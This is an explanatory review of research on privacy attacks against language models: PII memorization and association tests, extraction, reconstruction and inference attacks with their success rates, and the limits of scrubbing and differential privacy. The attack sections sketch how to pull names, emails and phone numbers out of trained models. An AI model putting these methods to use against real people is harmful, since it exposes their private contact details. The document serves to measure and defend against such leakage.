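# Extracting personal information from language models: attacks and measured leakage

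## Memorization, association and guessing: what counts as a leak

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, that includes the names, email addresses and phone numbers of real people. The model outputs some of these details when people use it. Such details are usually called personally identifiable information (PII). A name or a phone number can identify a person on its own. Quasi-identifiers, such as a birth date, postcode or gender, usually cannot identify a person individually but often do in combination.

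The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, adds one token to the text, and repeats. Under greedy decoding it always adds the most probable token, so a prompt yields the same answer every time. Under sampling it draws the token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the answers vary. The same probabilities are used to calculate a text's perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Lower perplexity means the model finds the text more predictable.

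Models are usually trained in stages. Pretraining uses the large general collection of text, and fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a company's correspondence.

An output is a verified leak if it matches PII in the training data. A match is needed because a string that only has the form of an email address may not belong to anyone. Checking for one requires access to the training data, which most companies keep secret. Researchers therefore often use the Enron corpus, a collection of more than half a million emails of employees of the American energy company Enron, which became public after the company collapsed. The corpus contains real names next to real addresses, and studying it exposes nobody who was not already exposed. It is also part of the Pile, a public text collection on which the research group EleutherAI trained several open models.

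### Two definitions and one test

*Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) distinguishes two ways a model can leak PII. A model has memorized a piece of PII if prompting it with some sequence from its training data makes it produce that PII under greedy decoding. It can associate the PII with its owner if an attacker who has never seen the training data can write a prompt, usually one containing the owner's name, that has the same effect. Suppose an email in the training data ends "See you Thursday, Marta Lindqvist", followed by her email address. The model has memorized the address if it completes the sign-off with it, and can associate the address with her if it correctly completes "the email address of Marta Lindqvist is". Association is more useful to an attacker targeting Lindqvist in particular, because the attacker is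 unlikely to know how her emails end.

Both definitions cover only what a model outputs, not how it produced that output. A model that was never trained on the address, but guesses it from her name and the usual conventions of office email, meets the definition of association as well as one that has stored it. Huang and colleagues were aware of this problem. Nearly all of Enron's own addresses had the form first name, dot, last name, so the team excluded them and kept 3,238 pairs of names and addresses at other domains.

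They tested three GPT-Neo models from EleutherAI, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model generated 100 tokens, and the first email address in the output counted as its answer. They also listed 28 standard patterns for turning names into addresses, and counted the correct answers that fit none of them. The results for the largest model follow.

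| What the prompt contained | Correct addresses | Share of all pairs | Correct, outside the standard patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens of the original text | 285 | 8.80% | 42 |
| The name, in a plain sentence | 1 | 0.03% | 1 |
| The name, in an imitated email header | 40 | 1.24% | 4 |
| The name, the domain and five example addresses | 1,200 | 37.06% | 17 |
| A naming rule with the same information and no model | 1,517 | 46.85% | – |

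The 42 addresses in the first row, about 1.3% of all pairs, are better evidence of memorization than the 285. An address that follows a pattern may also be memorized, so 1.3% could well be too low. But 200 tokens of an email thread can easily contain the address already, in an earlier header or signature, and Huang and colleagues describe no check for that.

For the email header, they did run a control, using the same number of addresses that do not occur in the training corpus. The prompt succeeded on 0.19% of these, against 1.24% of the addresses the model had trained on, so about one percentage point does seem to come from training on those particular addresses. It is less clear that this difference reflects association, because the header imitates a form that is common in the Enron emails. The team concedes in a footnote that an attacker without access to the training data is not supposed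 to know this form. Repetition also mattered. The median address occurred six times in the corpus, while the median among those the model completed from 200 tokens of context occurred 30 times.

Huang and colleagues judged the risk to any specific person to be low. Given only a name, the models almost never produced the email address. They did far better when also given the domain, but this doesn't help an attacker, because the naming rule, which applies the most common pattern among the five examples to the name, does better still. To achieve the 8.80% result, an attacker must already have the original context. The attacker won't have it if the training text is private, and if the text is public, anyone who has found the passage can read on to the address.

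The low accuracy from names alone was measured on small models and could rise with model size. With the header prompt, it rose from 0.22% at 125 million parameters to 1.24% at 2.7 billion. A larger model could also beat the naming rule, although it might only be better at guessing. The argument about context holds at any model size, but it is weakest when the attacker has the passage with the address blacked out.

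*Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended the name-only test to models of up to 20 billion parameters, using a nearly identical set of 3,294 pairs. The header prompt now got 3.31% right, while the plain sentence got only one address. In 69 of the 109 correct cases, the training data did not contain the address in that header form, and Shao and colleagues credit these to association. That may be right, but they did not test unseen addresses this time, and guessing would produce the same count. Their phone number results are better evidence of a leak, because a name gives no hint of a phone number. The 20-billion-parameter model got 25 of 3,101 right (0.81%) with its best prompt, which is a small share but hard to explain by naming habits.

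### How much of the answer was in the question

If naming habits can produce a correct address, one would like to know, for each hit, how much of the address the prompt had already given away. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, supply a measure, here called cue overlap. Let *s* be the target PII and *p* the prompt, both in lower case and without spaces or punctuation. Then

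c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

where LCS is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters that the two share, and |s| is the length of the target. The value runs from 0 to 1. For an email address the calculation treats the part before the @ and the domain separately, drops the ending such as ".com", and averages the two values weighted by length.

The prompt "name: Marta Lindqvist, email:" contains all 14 letters of the first part of the invented address marta.lindqvist@fernhill.example. The longest run it shares with "fernhill" is two letters, the "il" in "email", so the cue overlap is (14 + 2) / (14 + 8), or 0.73. If her address were heron77@fernhill.example, the longest shared runs would be one and two characters, and the overlap would be 3/15, or 0.20. If a model produced the second address from that prompt, no naming habit would explain it.

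Luo and colleagues applied the measure in 32 languages to three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, all trained on mC4, a public web collection. Given the 100 tokens that preceded an email address in the training data, the largest model completed the address in 1.08% of cases. The average overlap was 0.90 for hits and 0.50 for misses. When the team counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate fell to nearly zero. Phone numbers followed the same pattern, from a lower initial hit rate of 0.23%. In many of those hits, the prompt already contained a fax number or neighbouring extension that differed from the phone number by one or two digits.

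When the prompt contained a name instead of the original context, hits were even rarer (0.06% for email), and roughly four in five were Gmail addresses that closely followed the owner's name. The few phone numbers the models produced were all Russian, and the digits of each one already appeared in the email address in the prompt.

The cut-off at 0.5 can't by itself rule out memorization, because it removes every address that resembles its owner's name, and a model can memorize those as well as any others. If Marta Lindqvist's first address were stored word for word, this count would miss it. Luo and colleagues give better evidence in an appendix. They gathered 16,826 further examples, removed any whose address occurred in the training set, and found that at equal overlap the models predicted unseen addresses correctly about as often as seen ones. Eight membership inference attacks, which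 test whether a given text was in the training data, also did little better than chance.

This seems to conflict with the control of Huang and colleagues, in which the model recovered seen addresses more than six times as often as unseen ones. Repetition may explain the difference. Most of the Enron addresses that GPT-Neo got right had occurred dozens of times, whereas a contact detail on an ordinary web page may occur once or twice. Luo and colleagues also reran their analysis on the Enron corpus with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter EleutherAI model. The average overlap there was 0.77 for hits and 0.55 for misses, a much narrower gap, so memorization could explain more of the hits. Even the multilingual data include a handful of low-overlap hits, among them one Belarusian email address with an overlap of zero, and these are the most likely candidates for memorization in that study.

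The study's scope is narrower than its title suggests. The models it tested are old, and small by the standards of late 2026. The team could see only the models' outputs, so the result does not cover attacks that use a model's internals. It also does not cover anything that happens after pretraining, including the Janus attack, which uses fine-tuning to recover forgotten PII.

### A much higher figure

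One month later, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*. They searched the Pile for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet), checked 1,750 matches by hand and kept the 483 that were genuine. They then gave Pythia-6.9B, another EleutherAI model, up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each item. It reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly: 19.6% of the email addresses, 14.2% of the IP addresses and six of the 142 phone numbers. Even the smallest model they tried, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%.

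For email, that is eighteen times the rate Luo and colleagues found. But the samples differ a good deal. Luo and colleagues looked for pages that gave a person's name together with an email address and a phone number. Subramani and colleagues drew at random from all finds within each kind of source, so an address that occurs a thousand times was a thousand times more likely to be drawn than one that occurs once. Models also memorize frequently repeated text best. The sampling should therefore explain some of the gap, and the differences in models and languages should explain some of it too.

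The remaining difference is in what the two teams measured. Subramani and colleagues measured how often PII was reproduced, but did not check cue overlap or test unseen items. Their 13.6% is therefore an upper bound on memorization in that sample. The true share could be well below it, but is probably not close to zero, because an IP address can't be inferred from a person's name, and 14.2% of the IP addresses were reproduced in full. The surrounding text might still have contained the same number or one close to it, as happened with the fax numbers. Computing the cue overlap for 483 items would take a modest amount of work and would resolve much of this uncertainty.

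### Does it matter to the person concerned?

If a stranger types Marta Lindqvist's name into a model and gets her email address, she can get unwanted email whether the model memorized the address or inferred it. Staufer and Morehouse (2026) argue in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* that what counts for the people affected and for regulators is that a model reliably attaches a piece of information to a name, whatever the source.

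This seems right as an account of the harm, but the source still matters because the remedy depends on it. Deleting her address from the training data does not prevent a model from guessing it, because a guess does not depend on the address being there. A guess also adds little to what an attacker could already do by working through a list of naming patterns. The attacker also has to know which answers to believe. In the test with the 20-billion-parameter model, nearly 97% of names did not yield the right address, and nothing in a wrong address shows that it is wrong.

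The source of personal information is even harder to establish with deployed chatbots. In 2026, for example, there were reports of chatbots giving out private phone numbers. A chatbot that can search the web may have found the number online rather than memorized it. It may also have reproduced the number from its training data, or generated plausible digits that happen to be somebody's number, which is not so unlikely where most well-formed numbers are in use. Repeating the question with search switched off would narrow the possibilities, but an outsider cannot establish a verified leak without the training data.

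Staufer and Morehouse built a tool called LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe) to measure what the models behind chatbots link to ordinary names. 303 residents of the European Union used it to test GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on their own full names. Each participant chose three of 50 features, such as eye colour or employer, and entered the true values. The tool then sent GPT-4o unfinished sentences about the person and collected the completions. The top answer was right at least 60% of the time for 11 features, including sex or gender (94%), sexual orientation (84%) and eye colour (72%).

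Most of these features are easy to guess. One of the 11 is the number of people the participant has killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven people out of eight, and the correct answer is presumably zero. The study partly controls for base rates. The tool subtracts the score that an answer gets for an unspecified "this person", and answers were less consistent for 100 invented names used as a comparison. The authors also note that accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits such as blue eyes, where always answering "brown" would fail. They call this check exploratory and say they cannot rule out guesses from the name.

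The result for blue eyes has a further problem, because some of the unfinished sentences contained the first two letters of the participant's true answer, while others had random two-letter openings. According to the paper, every random opening included a vowel, so "bl" could only have come from a participant whose answer began that way. Subtracting the score for "this person" should cancel some of this advantage, but it is hard to say how much.

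Features that cannot be guessed from a name are more informative. GPT-4o got no phone numbers right in four attempts, no heights in 47, and two birth dates in 44. It got the occupation right for two of 30 people, although 25 of the 30 said that theirs could be found online. The tool tends to cut answers down to a single word, so it will have missed some correct occupations. For 100 famous people, by contrast, at least 83% of the birth dates that GPT-4o gave were correct, which guessing from a name cannot explain.

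## Extraction, reconstruction and inference: three attacks and what they recover

An attacker may know nothing about a model's training text, or may hold a whole document with only the names blacked out. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) defines three attacks that differ in how much the attacker already knows. The paper assumes that a company fine-tunes a public model on private text and lets outsiders query it. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters, but can send any prompt and read the probability of every next token. Assuming access to these probabilities is fairly generous, since a chat window returns only text.

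### The three games

Lukas and colleagues define each attack as a game. A challenger draws a training set, trains a model on it and gives the attacker a task. The rules specify what the attacker sees and what counts as success.

In extraction, the attacker sees none of the training text. The attacker does know how the company trained the model, what sort of text it used and how many distinct pieces of PII the text contains, and must hand in a list no longer than that number. If C is the set of PII in the training data and L is the attacker's list, then

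recall = |C ∩ L| / |C|

precision = |C ∩ L| / |L|

Recall, the game's official score, is the share of the PII in the training data that the attacker found. Precision is the share of the attacker's list that is actually in the training data. If the training text contains 1,000 names and the attacker lists 800, 240 of which are in the text, recall is 24% and precision is 30%.

In reconstruction, the challenger picks a random training sentence that contains PII, masks every piece of PII in it and gives the attacker the rest. The attacker has to name one particular masked item exactly. Inference has the same rules, except that the attacker also gets a list of candidates that includes the right answer. With 100 candidates, random guessing succeeds about 1% of the time.

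If a court published its judgments with the names removed and fine-tuned a model on the originals, an attacker would have everything needed for reconstruction. If the attacker also had a list of people who might be involved, the task would become inference.

### Estimating the risk to one name

Recall describes the whole training set. A company may also want to know how likely its model is to output one person's name to somebody who has no idea what to ask. Lukas and colleagues call this the name's extractability:

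Extractability(C) = Σ Pr(S) · Pr(C | S)

Here C is a single name, and the sum runs over every text S that could precede it. Each term multiplies the probability that the model writes S by the probability that it continues with the name. The sum has too many terms to compute, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens.

One could instead let the model write a great deal of text and count how often the name appears. This is slow, because names turn up only in certain places and any particular name is rare. Lukas and colleagues use a shortcut that assumes names occur only where grammar allows one and that one name could appear in place of another. They generate text, find the names in it with an automatic tagger, and look up the probability the model gave the target name in each of those places. If the target is "Marta Lindqvist" and the model wrote "the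 applicant, Ivo Keller, complained", they compute the probability of "Marta Lindqvist" after "the applicant,". The estimate is the average over all such places. It correlated with how often the models produced each name, although it missed some names that appeared in the generated text.

### Filling a gap in a known sentence

Suppose the attacker holds this sentence from an invented court file and wants the second name:

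"According to [MASK], the skipper [MASK] ran the ferry aground off Fernhill."

The attack has four steps.

1. A public model that is built to fill gaps replaces the other mask with something plausible, such as "Johnson". This name is probably wrong, but the sentence now reads normally up to the target.
2. The fine-tuned model continues "According to Johnson, the skipper" many times under sampling, and a tagger collects the names it produces. Lukas and colleagues used 64 candidates. Say they include Paul Marsh and Anton Weir.
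3. The attacker inserts each candidate into the gap.
4. The fine-tuned model computes the perplexity of each complete sentence, and the attacker answers with the name that gives the lowest.

An earlier attack simply let the model continue from the words before the gap and took the name it produced. Models of this type predict from left to right, so that attack ignores everything after the gap. The probability of the complete sentence has three factors:

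Pr(before) × Pr(name | before) × Pr(after | before, name)

The probability of a sentence with a candidate name filled in is the product of three probabilities: that of the text before the name, that of the name given that text, and that of the text after the name given everything before it. The first is the same for every candidate, and the older, prefix-only attack uses only the second. Suppose the model gives Paul Marsh a probability of 2% after "the skipper" and Anton Weir 0.5%. The prefix-only attack picks Marsh. But if the model was trained on a report about Weir's accident, it may give "ran the ferry aground off Fernhill" ten times the probability after Weir's name that it does after Marsh's. The product for Weir is then 2.5 times as high, and if both names have the same number of tokens, his sentence also has the lower perplexity.

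Step 2 is the weak point because it still draws its candidates from the words before the gap. On the Enron emails, the attack picked the right name about 70% of the time when that name was among the candidates, but the name was often missing. Inference avoids this problem because the attacker already has a list of candidates and starts at step 3.

### What the attacks recovered

Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on three collections: facts from cases at the European Court of Human Rights (ECHR), Enron emails, and Yelp reviews of doctors, dentists and health facilities. The main results concern people's names, and those below are for GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) trained without any privacy protection.

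| Attack and measure | ECHR | Enron | Yelp health reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, recall | 22.96% | 7.23% | 13.63% |
| Extraction, precision | 29.56% | 35.36% | 14.28% |
| Reconstruction, older prefix-only attack | 5.81% | 1.75% | 0.65% |
| Reconstruction, whole sentence | 18.27% | 12.68% | 1.69% |
| Inference, 100 candidates | 70.11% | 50.50% | 28.31% |
| Inference, 500 candidates | 51.03% | 34.14% | 15.55% |

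To test extraction, Lukas and colleagues sent 15,000 queries with an empty prompt and collected about 4 million tokens. They conclude from the result on ECHR court cases that an attacker can be confident that a generated name is in the training data, which seems too strong because seven in ten generated names were not. Precision was about 50% after the first 500,000 tokens and fell as the attacker collected more, so a shorter list is more reliable. Recall on the court cases depended considerably on model size and was only 9% for the smallest GPT-2.

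Using the words after the gap helped most on Enron, where reconstruction improved sevenfold. Emails tend to name the recipient at the start, so the older attack, which used only the words before the gap, had almost no context.

Inference has by far the highest figures, but it also requires the most from the attacker. At 70% accuracy, an attacker who already has the document with the names removed and a list of 100 people can usually pick the right one. The candidates also occurred elsewhere in the training data, so familiarity with a name would not be enough to single it out.

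Many names in the Enron and Yelp data are first names only, so recovering one may not identify anyone. Names in the ECHR data are more often full names, so the ECHR results are more worrying.

### Separating the private data from what the model already had

A public model can produce a celebrity's name without having trained on the private text. It can also infer a name from the prompt, for example when the name is masked in a greeting but appears in a homepage address after it. Lukas and colleagues call such cases baseline leakage. For extraction, they sampled 13 million tokens from the public model and discarded every name that appeared in them. For reconstruction and inference, they discarded every case the model already got right before fine-tuning.

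This is a good control because it compares a model with its own earlier state, and it should catch much of what cue overlap measures. But the filter can also remove real leaks, such as when an ordinary person in a court file shares a name with a famous actor.

Even with the control, some of the extracted names may be guesses. Fine-tuning on court cases also teaches a model which first names and surnames are common in them, and the model may combine the two into a name that happens to match a real person in the file. Half of the data served as a validation set that the target model never trained on. Counting the names the model produced that occur only in this half would have shown how often such chance matches happen. The inference results are better evidence of memorization because the model has to connect a name with one particular passage.

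The team also ran a membership inference attack on individual sentences. It compares a sentence's perplexity under the target model with its perplexity under other models that the attacker trains on similar text. On the undefended ECHR model, the attack had an AUC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. Given a random training sentence and a random unused one, it ranked the training sentence as the more likely training data in 96% of pairs.

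An attacker who can do PII inference can also do membership inference on sentences that contain PII. The attacker masks the name in a sentence and runs the inference attack on it. If the attack ranks the original name above the alternatives, the model probably trained on that sentence. An attacker who can do membership inference can't necessarily do PII inference, which is harder because the sentences it has to tell apart differ only in a name, while those in membership inference may differ in every word. In practice, sentences that were more vulnerable to membership inference were also easier to reconstruct.

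By contrast, sentences the model wrote from an empty prompt showed almost no sign of memorization. Extraction therefore seems to recover real names mostly in new sentences, so an attacker should not trust the claims in those sentences about the people named.

### Extraction from pretrained models

Lukas and colleagues studied only fine-tuning. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) ran extraction on seven pretrained models with 70 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. These models are small by current standards, but the team could check every output against 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the Enron part of the training data. Each run used 5,000 prompts, and the attacker saw only the text the model returned.

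Few of the apparent email addresses and phone numbers passed the check. With prompts that ask for contact details, GPT-Neo-1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 distinct strings per run that looked like email addresses, and 27 of them were verified. For phone numbers, 15 out of 939 were verified. The count of 27 is a lower bound because it leaves out real addresses from other parts of the Pile. Still, a study that counted every address-like string could overstate the leak many times.

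A blank email header drew an average of 374 verified addresses per run from GPT-J-6B, compared with 114 for the prompts that ask for addresses. The opening words of real training emails drew 413, so knowing some of the training text hardly helped with addresses. It helped more with phone numbers, raising the count from 76 to 180. Larger models also produced a higher proportion of real addresses. With the blank header, 0.3% of the address-like strings from the smallest model were verified, compared with 7.5% of those from GPT-J-6B.

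Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that a verified address may still be a guess, and their count includes the regular company addresses that Huang and colleagues left out. A model can also produce a real phone number by chance, since numbers in one office often differ only in the last few digits.

The team then sorted the addresses by how often they occur in the training data and counted those that appeared in at least one of the 63 runs.

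| Occurrences in the training data | Addresses | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

Lukas and colleagues had found that a name occurring twice as often leaks twice as often, but here the share barely changes at first and then rises sharply.

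Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured leakage. Lukas and colleagues counted how often a model produced each name, whereas Makhlouf and colleagues recorded whether an address ever appeared and pooled results from models of very different sizes. The top group also has no upper limit. If a typical address in it occurs ten times as often as one in the group below, a proportional effect would produce roughly the jump in the table.

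The flat part at the bottom is harder to reconcile with a proportional effect. Guessing could explain some of it, because a lucky guess does not depend on how often the address occurred. The difference between pretraining and fine-tuning could also contribute. In pretraining, a rare address is a tiny part of hundreds of gigabytes of text, and later training can overwrite any trace of it. Fine-tuning comes last and uses a much smaller dataset, often going through it several times, so a single occurrence may be enough for it to leak. Lukas and colleagues did find that names occurring only once could leak. They also noted that earlier research on models trained from scratch had found a steeper than proportional effect, and left the question open.

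### Stronger attacks

Outsiders can't check a commercial model's outputs against its training data. In *Effective PII Extraction from LLMs through Augmented Few-Shot Learning*, Cheng, Meng and colleagues (2025) used web searches instead. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded, for the contact details of lawyers, accountants, doctors and journalists. Each prompt included details of real people in the same profession as examples, which the attack gradually replaced with details that the model had produced and a search had confirmed.

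In 8,000 queries, the models produced details of 3,912 people that Cheng and colleagues could find on public web pages, a success rate of 48.9%. None of these is a verified leak. The team treats any real details that a model produces as training data, but concedes that a model may have inferred an email address from a person's name and occupation. The 48.9% includes cases where only the name and email address matched. Even in those cases, the model had to produce a real person's name and, usually, the right employer's domain, which takes more than knowing how email addresses are usually formed from names. The 1,187 cases in which the name, email address and phone number all matched are much harder to explain as guesses.

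The attack in *Private Investigator* (Keum, Shin and colleagues, 2025) first selects prompts using a substitute model whose training data the attacker knows. It tries every token in the vocabulary as a one-token prompt and keeps 20 that bring out many known pieces of PII and lead into different kinds of text. It then uses these on the target model, favouring prompts that it has used few times or whose outputs have low perplexity. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 117 million to 2.7 billion parameters and checked the extracted PII against the fine-tuning data.

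With 200,000 texts generated by Microsoft's Phi-2, the largest of the four models, the attack recovered up to 6,079 email addresses, about 8% of those in the Enron training set. The empty prompt of Lukas and colleagues recovered 5,119 from the same model with the same number of texts. The gap was larger on a small GPT-Neo (2,513 against 1,393), but another older method recovered 2,477 there, so optimizing the prompts added little to the best existing attack. An attacker who has the model's weights can recover more. In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) added a learned vector to the model's internal activations and recovered up to 13,399 more training-data names than the same prompts did alone.

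Repeated queries help an attacker who is targeting a particular person. *PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover the known email addresses of 308 people in the Enron corpus from GPT-J-6B. With only the name, the best single query succeeded for 2.6% of them, while 256 queries produced the right address at least once for 14.0%. When the attacker also had the text that preceded the address in the training data, repeated queries raised the rate from 15.6% to 39.0%, although another table in the paper gives 33.6% for what appears to be the same test.

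These hits match real training data, but with 256 attempts, some could be lucky guesses. Given only a name, 256 queries found the right phone number for 0.5% of people. Phone numbers are much harder to guess from a name than addresses are, so this low rate suggests that guessing contributed to the address hits. The attacker also has to work out which of the 256 answers is correct, perhaps by writing to the addresses.

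Prompting with the preceding text recovered 11.7% of phone numbers, which is much harder to explain by guessing. The exact wording of that text seems to matter. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Xompero and Zanzotto (2026) found that recovery drops sharply when the original wording is lost, even if the language stays the same. This suggests memorization, because a guess based on what a passage is about should still work when the passage is paraphrased.

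Nakka and colleagues also attacked a fine-tuned version of GPT-J-6B. With 256 queries, they recovered the email addresses of 58.1% of people from the name alone and of 73.1% from the preceding text.

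## What scrubbing and differential privacy protect, and what they leave

A company that fine-tunes a model on private text can reduce these leaks in two established ways. Scrubbing removes PII from the text before training. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any single record can change the model, without altering the text. Lukas and colleagues tested both on their fine-tuned models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 support some of their results and complicate others.

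### Scrubbing

A scrubber works through the training text sentence by sentence. An automatic tagger marks every word or phrase it classifies as a name, place, date or other type of PII, and the scrubber replaces each one with a mask. The model then trains on "[MASK] left [MASK] on [MASK]" rather than "Marta Lindqvist left Fernhill on 3 May". Some scrubbers give each person a fixed pseudonym instead. This keeps more of the meaning, but an attacker can then collect everything written about one pseudonym and may work out who the person is.

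Taggers miss some personal information. Lukas and colleagues cite results on clinical text, where tagging found 97% of names and 80% of care unit numbers. If a hospital's records contained 10,000 of each, 300 names and 2,000 care unit numbers would remain in the training text. The misses are probably not random, since a tagger that fails to recognise an unusual surname is likely to miss it each time it appears.

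A description can also identify someone without containing anything a tagger is designed to detect. Anyone in Fernhill could identify "the only woman ever to captain the Fernhill ferry" without being told her name. According to Lukas and colleagues, no publicly available tagger could mark such descriptions in 2023.

### Differential privacy

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each calculated from a batch of records. The usual DP method caps how far any one record can push a step and then adds random noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, M the training procedure, and O any set of possible outcomes. Training satisfies DP if

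Pr(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. Lukas and colleagues used ε = 8. Ignoring δ, this means that including a person's record in the training data can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^8, or about 2,981. Suppose a model trained without Marta Lindqvist's record would output her phone number once in a million attempts. A model trained with her record could output it at most 2,981 times in a million, or about 0.3% of the time. If the starting probability were one in a thousand, the limit would exceed 100% and rule out almost nothing. These are worst cases, and actual leakage is usually far lower.

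Differential privacy protects whoever contributed a record, whereas PII concerns the person the record is about. These are often the same person, but in a company's email they may well not be. Suppose five colleagues each write an email mentioning that Marta Lindqvist has diabetes. Removing any one email leaves four others with the same fact, so the model can learn it without breaking the guarantee. Protecting Lindqvist would require comparing the dataset with all five emails to the dataset with none. At ε = 8, the factor by which an output's probability may differ then grows from e^8, or about 2,981, to e^40, or about 2 × 10^17. Even at ε = 1, eight emails would bring the factor back to e^8. Setting ε low enough to protect whole groups of records is rarely practical, because the company doesn't know in advance how many records share a fact, and the extra noise damages the model.

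DP also limits only the increase over what the model would have produced anyway. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, argue that it therefore does not directly bound extraction, which depends on the absolute probability that the model outputs a text. In an extreme case, a program that ignored its training data and always printed the same phone number would satisfy DP with ε = 0, but an attacker would still extract that number if it happened to be in the data. Liu and colleagues found milder cases in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Enron emails, where some easily extracted fragments already had a high probability under the public model.

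Differential privacy (DP) limits what a model can memorize from one record, but it doesn't prevent the model from inferring personal information from common patterns. If Lindqvist's email address follows her employer's usual format, a model trained with DP may still produce it.

### The results of 2023

Lukas and colleagues ran their attacks on GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on the ECHR court cases with each defence.

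| Measure | No defence | DP (ε = 8) | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, recall | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Extraction, precision | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference, 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference, AUC | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity on unseen text | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Scrubbing reduced the success of all three PII attacks to almost nothing, and the remaining 1% success rate for inference is what random guessing among 100 candidates would achieve. It did much less against membership inference, where the AUC fell only from 0.96 to 0.82, presumably because a scrubbed sentence keeps all its words except the PII. If the dataset consists of cancer patients' notes, recognising one sentence as training data may be enough to reveal a diagnosis. DP reduced membership inference to chance.

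DP raised the model's perplexity from 9 to 14. Scrubbing raised it to 16, although much of that increase probably comes from names the model can no longer predict, which is the intended effect of scrubbing. The paper's summary also gives a value of 14 for the undefended model, but this applies when PII in the model's output is masked. Comparing the DP model with that value would wrongly suggest that DP did not increase perplexity.

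DP helped less on the other two collections. Extraction recall fell from 7.2% to 2.3% on Enron and from 13.6% to 6.5% on the Yelp health reviews. But Lukas and colleagues never saw a DP model leak a name that occurred only once in the training data, which undefended models sometimes did.

### How far to trust the remainders

The zeros for scrubbing probably understate leakage, because the same tagger scrubbed the data and measured the leak. If the tagger overlooks an unusual surname, the name stays in the training text and the model may learn it. If the model later produces that name, the tagger will probably overlook it again and not count it. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leakage. They cite a benchmark in which taggers found between 77% and 93% of PII, depending on how they were trained. It is unknown how much of the missed PII the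 scrubbed models would have leaked.

The 3% left under DP may be too high because it could include chance matches, in which the model combines a common first name and surname into a real applicant's name. Lukas and colleagues did not count these matches, so what follows is an interpretation of their numbers.

Several of those numbers suggest guessing. Without DP, recall rose considerably with model size, as expected of memorization, but with DP it stayed at about 3% for all three sizes tested. Of the names the DP models produced, 97% were not in the training data. On Enron, the DP model leaked email addresses, which usually resemble their owners' names, but no real phone numbers.

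The 8% for inference is harder to explain this way, since chance is 1% and the team had removed the cases the public model got right. But a model that had learned to match names to countries could narrow 100 candidates to about a dozen in a Turkish case, for example, and a random guess among those would be right about 8% of the time.

### Later evidence on scrubbing

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, avoided one source of doubt by using invented PII that no public model could have seen. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit and added follow-up requests containing an invented person's details, such as a request to draft an email to a doctor. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B on these conversations.

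The attack starts from text about the target and searches for likely completions. It keeps hundreds of partial answers open so that it does not discard a correct answer whose first token is unlikely. For cities and birth dates, it then ranks merely common answers lower by favouring those that are much more probable after the text about the target than after a neutral phrase such as "The date of birth is".

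When given a person's medical record with the PII removed, the attack placed the right city among its top 50 answers for 22.6% of people, compared with 8.0% before fine-tuning. But it did almost as well, at 22.3%, when given the person's name and generic text instead of the record, so part of the gain may come from learning which cities are common in the dataset. The success rate for birth dates rose from zero to 2.6%. This is also weak evidence of memorization, because guessing 50 random dates from the right year or two would do better when the record gives the patient's age.

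Furukawa and Oprea then scrubbed the data with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that Lukas and colleagues had also used. It found every email address and nearly every name, but it left 38% of locations unmasked. The paper reports nearly half because it also counts locations masked under the wrong label. Presidio also masked far too much other text. Only 13% of what it marked as dates were dates, and many of the rest were numbers such as medication quantities.

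Scrubbing raised perplexity only slightly, from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical data, but it did more harm to the model's usefulness. When a task required personal details that the user had supplied, only 64% of the scrubbed medical model's answers were free of leftover masks. Furukawa and Oprea did not report attacks on the scrubbed models, so their study shows what scrubbing missed but not how much of it leaked.

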